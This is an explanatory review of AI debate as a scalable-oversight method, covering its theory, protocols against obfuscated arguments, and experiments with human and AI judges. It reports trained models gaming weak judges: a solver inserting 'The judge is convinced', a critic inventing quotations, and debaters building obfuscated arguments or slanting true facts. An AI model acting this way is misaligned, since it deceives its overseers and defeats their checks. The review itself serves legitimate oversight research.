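# AI debate and whether non-experts can judge superhuman AI advisers

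## The debate proposal and the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who rely on them. Two systems argue over the answer to a question, and a person who knows less than either picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while they worked at OpenAI.

Suppose a legislator must vote on a pension reform and asks an AI system how the reform would affect public debt over forty years. The system returns a figure and several hundred pages of modelling. Neither she nor her staff can redo the work, and any explanation she asks for would come from the same system. She can judge only whether the answer looks right. Training a system by rewarding answers that look right does not help her. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare this training to paying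 a physicist according to how good the answers seem to a layperson, which encourages careless and wrong answers.

Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that let a weaker supervisor reliably judge the work of a more capable AI system. In debate, one such method, two AI systems, or two people standing in for them, argue over an answer and a judge picks the winner. The judge is a person or a weaker AI model who lacks the debaters' knowledge or ability. The word "debate" also covers techniques in which several models discuss a question and take a majority vote, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats these as a separate family because no judge decides the outcome. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one expert argues for an assigned answer. In most studies, that answer is wrong half the time. The legislator with her single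 adviser is in a similar position, except that nobody has told her how likely the adviser is to be wrong.

### The rules of the game

The 2018 game has five rules:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be identical.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which debater won.
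5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each plays to maximise its chance of winning.

The judge also needs to know what counts as winning. Irving and colleagues suggest favouring the debater "who said the most useful true thing".

The debate proposal uses the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Two debaters, customarily called Alice and Bob, give different answers. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The debaters do not list every consideration for and against each destination, and a debater who switches to a new line of argument concedes the old one, so Alice loses if she abandons Alaska for Hawaii halfway through.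 A debate therefore follows a single path through what may be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints. If both debaters are strong, the path they take is evidence about the whole tree.

"AI Safety via Debate" compares debate to the board game Go. A novice watching two masters cannot tell a good move from a bad one, but can check that both players follow the rules and count the score at the end. The winner is probably the stronger player. AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, reached superhuman strength using only the rules of the game to determine who won.

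### Counting primes with a weak judge

One example in the 2018 paper shows exactly how the mechanism works. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are up to 16. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. She must split the range in two and give a count for each half, with the two counts adding up to seven. Bob picks the half whose count he says is false, and Alice must split that half the same way.

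| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 1 at 15, 0 at 16 | 15 |

Alice must eventually claim that 15 is prime. The judge has checked only four small sums and whether one number is prime, without counting all the primes. Alice could have put the overcount elsewhere, such as between 1 and 8, but Bob would have challenged that half instead, because if a total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false. If she had said six, she could have answered every challenge truthfully. Doubling the range adds only one split, so a dispute about the primes up to a million takes about twenty splits.

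Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the computing resources needed to solve them, gives this a general form. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, which theorists commonly treat as feasible. Given one answer and one piece of supporting evidence, such a judge can settle problems in the class NP, where every correct "yes" has evidence that is quick to check. For example, a pair of smaller factors proves that a number is not prime. Nobody knows a comparably short proof for the exact number of primes below some huge bound.

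With a second debater, Bob, Alice wins under perfect play only if she has an opening statement after which she can answer every reply he might make, at every turn, in a way that leads the judge to find for her. More turns allow debate to settle harder problems. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP, and specialists believe it is far larger. It includes counting primes and perfect play in any board game of limited length.

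The paper calls these arguments "analogies only". The proof assumes a judge who applies a fixed procedure without error, and debaters who have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. People and trained models meet none of these conditions. The theorem does show that a weak judge can, in principle, supervise answers far beyond those it can check directly.

### The central claim, and where the debate takes place

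The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting. If the claim holds, they hope that both debaters will do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can, that ordinary training methods will find this strategy, and that the resulting systems will be about as capable as systems trained without such a safeguard. In 2018 they offered one small experiment with images of handwritten digits, and they listed many doubts, including that judges may simply hold on to what they already believe.

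Debate was proposed as a way to train AI systems. Two copies of a model debate, a judge decides which one wins, and the winner is rewarded. Over many rounds, the model learns which answers hold up against an opponent's objections. People don't have to judge every debate, because another model can learn to predict their verdicts and judge in their place. Once training is over, the system can simply state its answer without a debate. A legislator who consulted such a system would see an answer much like the one she sees today, but her reason for trusting it would be that the system was trained through debates judged by other people or by models imitating them.

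Researchers have only recently tested this kind of training seriously. In the Google DeepMind study *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell as training continued. Adding the critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers.

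However, the result depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic swayed the judge by writing at length and won almost every contest. The starting model already solved somewhat under two-thirds of the problems, so the critic must have been defeating many correct solutions. For debate to work, it must also be hard to refute a true claim.

### Obfuscated arguments

In the prime-counting game, Bob always knew which half contained the lie, but the main theoretical objection to debate is about cases where he does not know where the lie is.

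In 2019 Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI had pairs of people debate puzzles from a book called *Thinking Physics*, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. In free-form exchanges, the dishonest debater dodged questions and steered attention away from weak points, so the team made each round focus on a single disputed claim. Dishonest debaters then exploited vague wording, deciding afterwards what they had meant. The team responded by adding cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a copy of the debater as it was when it made the statement. The copy doesn't know what was said later in the debate, so it has trouble adjusting its story to fit.

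These repairs left one problem unsolved. Under the rules, an argument stood unless the opponent could point out a flaw, so a dishonest debater could make a very large argument with a small error in it. Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). An obfuscated argument is a long argument known to contain an error that neither debater can find. Barnes and Christiano also describe how a dishonest debater could build one. The debater picks a sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, argues that the sub-claim supports the answer, and repeats. After enough repetitions, the debater has many false but plausible premises from which almost anything follows, and need not know which premises are false.

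Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know to be a product of smaller numbers, although nobody has published its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factors, arguing that it has none below some number X and none above X. One of those two statements must be false, but the honest debater would have to be able to factor the number to say which.

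A dishonest debater can claim that any long, sound argument contains a mistake somewhere, so an honest debater has to do more than make the same claim about a flawed one. Consider two arguments of a thousand steps each, one with no errors and the other with a single error. In both cases, one debater tells the judge that the argument holds, and the other says it contains a flaw that nobody can find. A judge who checks a random step of the flawed argument will find it correct 999 times out of 1,000. Accepting objections that don't locate the error would let dishonest debaters defeat sound arguments, and rejecting them would let obfuscated arguments win.

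Barnes and Christiano concede that the RSA case would probably not fool anyone for long, since the two proofs look so different. Their physics debates worry them more. As far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had studied. The honest arguments were also long and fragile. Some ran to about thirty claims when only partly expanded, and judges often needed 99% confidence in a single step to decide correctly. This evidence comes from one team's work on one kind of puzzle, and it does not show how often trained models would argue this way. But the underlying difficulty is general. An expert may know an answer through concepts and experience that a layperson lacks, and the only argument the layperson could follow may be so long that the expert cannot vouch for each step.

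They concluded that a judge can trust two kinds of argument: those small enough for the debaters to check in full, and those robust enough to survive a few errors. Each of the main replies relies on one of these two kinds.

### Writing the whole argument down

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) require Alice to write out every step of her reasoning. Bob reads all of it and names one step he believes is wrong, and the judge examines only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any computation of feasible length, the honest debater can win with little more effort than doing the computation once, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. Obfuscation fails because Bob has the resources to check everything Alice has written.

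A second version of the protocol allows for human judgements that vary from person to person. In the paper's example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and estimates a three-quarters probability that a person would find a clear flaw in its method. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study. Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three-quarters, and otherwise Bob wins. This version needs more human judgements, and the number grows as the final result becomes more sensitive to small shifts in the raters' opinions.

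The protocol requires a complete argument of manageable length that people could in principle have checked line by line. Both models must also predict human judgements very accurately, and the paper leaves open what happens when those judgements are wrong on some set of questions. When the system is in use, the two models still debate, but without human judges, and the user accepts the answer unless the second model points out a flaw.

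### Putting probabilities on the steps

Many arguments are too long to write out. For these, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives Bob a different task. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice must then find a sub-claim where his estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that sub-claim.

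Suppose Alice offers ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. To earn a large reward, Alice would have to pick out an estimate that is badly wrong, so the burden of finding the flaw now falls on her rather than on Bob. Since she does not know where it is, she will usually pick a true sub-claim, where his estimate is off by only ten percentage points and her reward is correspondingly small. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point.

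The same move could also hurt an honest Alice. Bob could put 90% on each of ten true sub-claims, declare the conclusion doubtful, and be penalized only a little for being slightly wrong about each. The protocol therefore relies on an assumption called stability, which says that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims must not greatly change the probability of the conclusion. This rules out chains of reasoning in which every link must hold, but it allows a claim that most studies support a drug when two-thirds of them do, since a sixth of all the studies would have to be discredited before the majority disappeared.

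Under this assumption, an honest Alice who can answer her own sub-claims wins against any Bob. Against a dishonest Alice, Bob does well on average with computing power comparable to hers, whether or not her argument is stable, although the computing power he needs rises steeply with the number of sub-claims in each round. The protocol therefore errs towards rejection, and a true conclusion supported only by fragile arguments will lose. The guarantee also applies to a range of questions taken together, so it can fail on a particular one. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error and are listed as authors on the July 2026 version.

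### Results of 2026

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how much of a debate the judge has to read. They call the minimum number of bits the judge must read to decide a problem correctly its debate query complexity, and prove that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, this number grows only with the logarithm of the size of the input. In one of their constructions, Alice writes down the result of every elementary step of a computation and Bob points to one that does not follow. For a computation of a million steps, the judge reads about 23 bits, twenty to locate the step Bob points to and three to check it. The debaters in these proofs have unlimited computing power, so the result concerns the judge's time and does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments.

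*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improves on prover-estimator debate for debaters with limited computing power. Bob may either object that Alice's argument depends too delicately on its parts, in which case she loses if he is right, or pursue one sub-claim chosen at random with odds that the protocol prescribes. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support her when no majority does. She must then be misreporting at least a sixth of all the papers, so a random pick among those she cites exposes her at least a quarter of the time, even if Bob doesn't know where the lie is. If the sub-claims need breaking down further, the chances at each level multiply, so a single debate with three such levels has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching her, and repeating the debate makes detection nearly certain. Honesty is the best strategy for both sides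 on each individual question, which prover-estimator debate could not guarantee.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better than theirs on problems of this kind if it uses human judgement only by asking people questions, without access to how they arrive at their answers. This limit matters for legislative work. The claim "Most studies find that the reform raises employment" may be robust, but "This bill of 300 clauses contains no loophole" is false if a single clause is bad, and checking one clause at random has a 1 in 300 chance of finding it. For a claim like that, the remaining hope is that the opposing system can read the entire bill and spot the loophole, as in doubly-efficient debate.

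Robustness may even make the second debater unnecessary. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate requires two equally able systems, one of them truthful, and that both conditions may fail in practice. They construct proofs that let a single untrusted system convince a weak checker, provided the result would stay the same if a small share of the answers from the people or databases consulted were wrong. No such method can work for every computation, again because some are too fragile.

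These theorems all establish that a winning honest strategy exists, but a model still has to learn it. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) analyse how debaters learn when they must infer the judge's standard from verdicts. They find cases in which two opposed debaters never learn the truth, although two cooperating debaters would learn it after a fixed number of mistakes. They also find that a hundred wrong verdicts can cause many times that number of mistakes, whereas in ordinary learning from labelled examples, a hundred wrong labels need not cause many more than a hundred mistakes.

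Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that many different sets of true statements can win the same debate, so even when the verdict is correct, a system with an aim of its own can choose among them. In their model, a debater slants its reports too slightly to affect the outcome, but the information it passes to the judge on an unrelated matter builds up with every round. An adviser could similarly give the legislator an accurate forecast for the pension reform while selecting the supporting facts to influence her vote on something else.

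## Whether a judge who knows less than the debaters can find the right answer

The theorems about debate assume a judge who never makes a mistake, so experiments are needed to test whether real judges can pick the right side. These experiments are hard to design because the debaters must be more capable than the judge, but the researchers must already know the right answer to score the verdict. In 2018, Irving and colleagues also had no AI systems that could out-argue people. They proposed giving the debaters more information than the judge as a substitute for greater ability, which they describe as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". The debaters see a text or an image that the judge does not, and they can pass on only a small part of it.

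"AI Safety via Debate" tested the method on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image-recognition program trained to name a digit from a few of its pixels. Given six random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two programs saw the whole image. One claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing six pixels in total, which they could not falsify. The judge then decided which of the two digits fitted the pixels better, and it was right 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

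These figures overstate the benefit, because the judge chose among ten digits when working alone and between two in the debate. Irving and colleagues also ran a harder version, in which the judge considered all ten digits and the liar won whenever the judge picked a wrong one. Accuracy with six pixels was then 74.4%, still well above 59.4%. Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Debaters could reveal only pixels in the pen stroke, so an honest debater could not point to the blank space where an 8 would have a line.

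### Short debates about stories

Experiments with people have mostly used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories of around 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to argue for a correct or an incorrect answer and to back each argument with up to three short quotations. They gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with each story. Every worker answered some questions with the story alone, some with the quotations added, and some with both quotations and arguments. Workers did best when they had the quotations but not the arguments.

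One possible reason was that the writers had not replied to each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added written rebuttals in a second experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They picked 16 judges who had done well in a trial and allowed them five minutes per judgement. The judges, who could decline to answer, were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with them and 72.2% after the rebuttals. The differences were too small to show that arguments did harm, but there was no sign that they helped.

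### Hiding the story from the judge

These judges could skim the story and ignore the debaters. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested judges who could not read the story. At New York University, two people who had read a science-fiction story defended different answers to a question about it, one right and one wrong. Each debater could write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, and the software highlighted genuine quotations so that the judge could rely on them. After each round, the judge estimated how likely each answer was, questioned the debaters, and chose whether to continue. The judge lost points for every extra round, which discouraged waiting until the debaters had revealed most of the story. On average, a debate revealed 3.5% of it.

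The single expert in a consultancy had twice as much space per turn as each debater. Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 25. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4 for consultancies. Because some questions were ambiguous or had a doubtful official answer, Michael and colleagues estimate that the best achievable score was about 92.5%.

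Michael and colleagues then reviewed the wrong verdicts and recorded the causes, often several for one verdict. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get a decisive piece of evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote that evidence. The most common cause of wrong verdicts in debates was that the honest debater left out important evidence, which happened in 46% of them. In 38% the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25% the judge stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. The researchers expect better debaters and better-trained judges to make fewer of these mistakes, though they accept that dishonest debaters would improve too.

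All 19 participants were university employees, and they served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student. Practised debaters are reasonable stand-ins for capable AI systems, but practised judges may well do better than the public would. The researchers introduced consultancy in June 2023, four months after the debates began, and the mix of participants changed over that time, so the ten-point difference is less reliable than one from a tightly controlled trial would be.

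When GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much text per round as people did and often repeated itself. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. When human consultants defended the wrong answer, judges were right only 60% of the time. A second adviser adds little when the first is unconvincing in defending a wrong answer, so this result gives limited reassurance about systems that are better at deception.

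### Making the debaters more persuasive

A few months later, AI debaters did produce a clear benefit. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of hidden story and a tool that marked verified quotations. Debates ran for three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. To make the debaters more persuasive, they had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used a model to pick the most convincing one. They recruited 30 people as judges and kept 21, selected for agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. The table gives the share of questions judges answered correctly.

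| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

An AI judge that read the story scored 92.5%. The 54% score in consultancy is close to the 50% a judge would get by believing every consultant.

Khan and colleagues then varied the debaters' skill. They held a tournament among 20 debaters built from four language models and rated each by how often it persuaded an AI judge. Being more persuasive helped debaters more when they argued for the correct answer than when they argued for the wrong one, so when two copies of the same model debated, judges were right more often if the model was more persuasive. In consultancy, more persuasive models made judges less accurate. This is some of the best evidence for the central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. However, it comes from one kind of question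 and from models whose earlier training had already inclined them towards honesty, which may have made them worse at arguing for wrong answers.

Much of the benefit came from the quotations. AI judges were less accurate without them, and did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, much as the online workers had in 2022. Khan and colleagues explain that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not tell. Letting human judges ask questions during the debate did not improve their accuracy. However, they were more accurate when they were more confident. Discarding verdicts given with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. Confidence was a less reliable guide for the New York judges, who were right 88% of the time when they were at least 95%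 confident.

### When the judge can see everything

If debate helps mainly by revealing evidence hidden from the judge, it should help less when nothing is hidden. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this at Google DeepMind with nine sets of questions covering reading, mathematics, science, logic and images. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four AI models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, acted as judges. In the three reading sets, where the judge could not see the article, debate beat both consultancy and the judge's unaided answer, except with the weakest judge, which did no better with debate than alone. Judges that could read the article did best.

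Most of debate's benefit disappeared on the text questions where judge and debaters saw the same material. GPT-3.5 judged slightly better with a debate than without one, and for Gemini 1.0 Pro the difference was not significant. The weakest judge and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging debates between copies of itself, both judged better without a debate. More persuasive debaters still raised accuracy, but by less than in Khan and colleagues' experiments, and mainly where the judge could not see the article.

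Kenton and colleagues offer two reasons not to give up on debate. First, developers train models largely to answer questions directly, so judging an argument between two other models is an unfamiliar task, and training might help. Second, the researchers only instructed their models to debate, whereas the theory concerns models that have learned through training to do it well.

### AI judges since 2025

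In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) examined how large the gap between judge and debater can be. They rated models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point advantage wins about ten games for each one lost. On three of their four sets of questions, more capable judges were right more often, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. The researchers used such trends to estimate how well a trusted model could oversee a stronger one, either directly or through a chain of intermediate models that each check the next.

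At a gap of 400 points, the estimated chance of success is 51.7% in debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% in the three other oversight games. However, a judge who flips a coin is right in half of all debates, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. As the gap widens, the estimate for debate settles at about 50%. The debate estimates are extrapolated from simple debates between untrained debaters, so they do not establish a limit on what debate can do, but they do mean that good results at a small gap cannot be assumed to hold at a large one.

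*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, examines when debate helps a judge who sees the whole problem. A strong model answered programming problems or visual logic puzzles, a copy of it acted as a critic who agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In three of five model pairings, judges gave better verdicts with the critic than when they heard only from the model that answered, mostly because they accepted fewer wrong answers. The critic made no difference in the other two.

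In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In one of the failed pairings, reviewers found that the judge had done its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts when there was no critic, but in only 16–31% when there was one. With a critic present, it summarised the critic's argument without testing it. Because there were only five pairings, the researchers treat this explanation as a hypothesis. One critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals hardly ever changed a verdict.

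Rebuttals mattered more in the August 2026 mathematics study, in which Kenton and colleagues trained a solver and a critic through debate. The judge became easier to fool when they switched off its step-by-step reasoning and limited it to very short responses. The critic had learned to invent quotations from the solver's work, and the weakened judge often believed them. Letting the solver answer the critic made up for much of the judge's weakness.

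They also tried training the critic with the known answers. It learned to label solutions accurately as right or wrong when trained to do that, but improved only slowly when trained to convince the judge of the correct verdict. A system may therefore be able to identify the right answer, and be rewarded for convincing a weaker judge of it, but still have trouble doing so.

### From a hidden story to a superhuman adviser

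In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call an information gap a poor proxy for a gap in ability, because a judge who has not read a story would understand it if given the text, while a legislator given every equation in a pension model may still not understand the model. They had a weaker AI model judge expert-level questions on which two stronger models disagreed. Standard debate led to the right answer 49.2% of the time, roughly the same as picking one of the two answers at random. Accuracy was 62.1% when the two stronger models could change their answers and worked together to find the source of their disagreement. That method relies on models that reason in good faith, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, whereas debate was meant for cases where nobody can count on this.

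The researchers who hid stories accept the distinction, but Michael and colleagues reply that hiding the text is closer to judging a far more knowledgeable system than imposing a time limit is. Khan and colleagues expect other subjects to have their own equivalents of a verified quotation, such as simulations in mathematics and experimental data in physics. This seems plausible for a dispute about what a statute says or what a trial measured, but a forecast of public debt forty years ahead has no obvious equivalent. Michael and colleagues also point out that some expertise consists of patterns learned from very many examples, which an expert may be unable to justify in a few checkable claims.

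In the AI-judge studies, judges and debaters differ in ability but are similar in design and training. Kenton and colleagues (2026) concede that people overseeing superhuman systems may fail in ways that such experiments do not reveal. They add that developers may in practice use each generation of models to judge the next, which would keep the gap in ability small at every step. This would help only if errors did not accumulate from step to step, and in the calculations of Engels and colleagues, every step has to succeed.

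The reading experiments also offered two answers, one of which was known to be correct, so one debater always argued for the correct answer. Khan and colleagues used only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered the same way and found unambiguous. By contrast, two forecasts of a pension reform could both be wrong, and the question "How would the reform affect families?" has no single correct answer. Researchers need known answers to measure accuracy. Irving and colleagues give another reason for assigning one debater to lie, which is that honesty is the best strategy if the honest debater beats every liar.

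The 2026 studies relax the format by letting the first model produce its own answer, although each problem still has a correct answer. For more open questions, Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters would have to find out from the judge what the judge wants to know and why. They warn that debaters could use this conversation to persuade the judge to frame the question in a way that works against the judge's interests.

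The comparison with consultancy is also harsh, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Few people would keep such an adviser, and an imperfect adviser can still be useful. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people without it. Michael and colleagues defend the design as a worst case, which shows how badly training on human ratings could go when people cannot tell true answers from false ones. The design also gives the judge the same starting odds in debate and consultancy.

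In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues called consultancy a weak baseline and added a fairer test, in which the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. That answer was correct on 88% of the hidden-article questions and 84% of the other text questions. Judges who heard only this consultant were at least as accurate overall as judges who heard a debate, and more accurate on the hidden-article questions. But they believed the consultant about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. Judges who heard a debate rejected far more of the wrong answers, but also some of the right ones.

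Whether a second, opposing adviser is worth having depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A legislator with a generally sound adviser might be right just as often without a second one, and would have less to read. If a single bad answer could do lasting damage, she has more reason to want someone arguing against her adviser. The same applies to training, where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. The three successful pairings in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* are stronger evidence for debate in this respect than the earlier results in which debate beat consultancy, because the single adviser in those pairings was also free to defend its own answer.

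## Whether prior beliefs and persuasive rhetoric mislead the judge

The reading experiments used fiction, so judges had no prior opinion about what happened in a story, but a legislator judging a debate about pensions already has opinions about them. In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether it fits one's existing beliefs rather than by its logic. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. His rebuttal may also depend on a premise that both debaters know is true but the judge rejects. Suppose the legislator assumes that everyone retires as soon as the law allows, and Bob's correct forecast relies on many people working longer. Alice does not have to deny that they do, because she can leave the legislator's assumption uncorrected.

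Irving and colleagues suggested several remedies, including taking a majority vote among randomly chosen judges, giving more weight to better judges, changing the instructions, identifying questions that people cannot judge reliably, and training judges. Psychological research offered some support. Earlier researchers had partly predicted people's belief bias from their cognitive ability and open-mindedness, and people can score higher on science tests when asked for what is known instead of what they believe. Irving and colleagues also expected skilled debaters to try to influence the judge's belief bias, which would help only if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify.

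Researchers now use the term "judge hacking" for winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors rather than by being right. A debater can learn to exploit a mistake that the judge makes every time, but it cannot plan around random ones. When Kenton and colleagues trained a solver without a critic, it learned to insert remarks like "The judge is convinced" into its mathematics solutions. Human judges are vulnerable to subtler versions of this. In a study by Michael and colleagues, the dishonest debater had appealed to a judge's false intuition in 29% of the debates that judges got wrong. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) likens such weaknesses to bugs in the judge, and mentions bribery and coercion as worse possibilities.

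### Contested claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) examines whether debate helps people with strong opinions. The researchers surveyed 650 people in the United States about the origin of COVID-19, vaccines and masks, and kept 68 who gave clear and consistent answers. Half of these held mainstream scientific views, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work.

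The judges then assessed specific claims, such as that homemade cloth masks are worse than surgical ones at blocking viral particles. They gave an answer, questioned either two opposing AI debaters or a single AI consultant over three rounds, and answered again. The AI systems could cite both reliable sources and misinformation, and the judges could not look at the sources. The table gives the share of correct answers before and after the questioning.

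| Judges | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| Sceptical | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% |
| All | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |

Debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream judges and sceptics by about seven percentage points. Mainstream judges were right 15.2 points more often after a debate than after a consultancy, while the difference for sceptics was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The groups differed mainly in how they responded to consultancy. When a consultant argued against an answer that the judge had got right, only 39.5% of mainstream judges still gave the right answer afterwards, compared with 60.9% of sceptics.

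The equal gains are encouraging, but this was a mild test of belief bias. Sceptics started only two points below mainstream judges in the debates, so their views on the pandemic had little effect on their answers to these claims. The judges' confidence in their first answers is better evidence of such bias. After a debate, judges corrected 61.5% of their low-confidence wrong answers but only 33.3% of their high-confidence ones. After consultancy, they corrected 41.9% of their high-confidence wrong answers, though this difference from debate could easily be due to chance.

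The comparison between the two methods also has a flaw. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Starting accuracies were similar, so the debate judges were no better informed to begin with, but they had more practice and were probably more careful readers, which may explain some of debate's ten-point overall advantage.

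### Mistaken beliefs about unfamiliar science

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (October 2026) avoided this problem by having each person judge only one debate or consultancy. Their five experiments had 507 participants and covered ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. For each topic, roughly half the participants began with a false general belief.

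One topic was supersonic aircraft. Someone who thinks nobody has ever built a reliable one will probably also reject the true statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false alternative was that the government had only paid for exploratory research and then lost interest. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. One cited Concorde, and the other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Participants were not allowed to look anything up.

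Among the 92 people who judged a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Confidence rose in both groups, but more in the consultancy group.

The two groups started ten points apart, so comparing their gains makes debate look better than it was. Part of the gap arose because 45 of the 92 debate judges held the false general belief, compared with 32 of the 80 in consultancy. At the end the groups were about nine points apart, and chance would produce a gap that large between groups of this size about one time in four. The debate judges' final accuracy of 57.6% is also close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 92 people tossing coins would do at least as well about one time in eleven.

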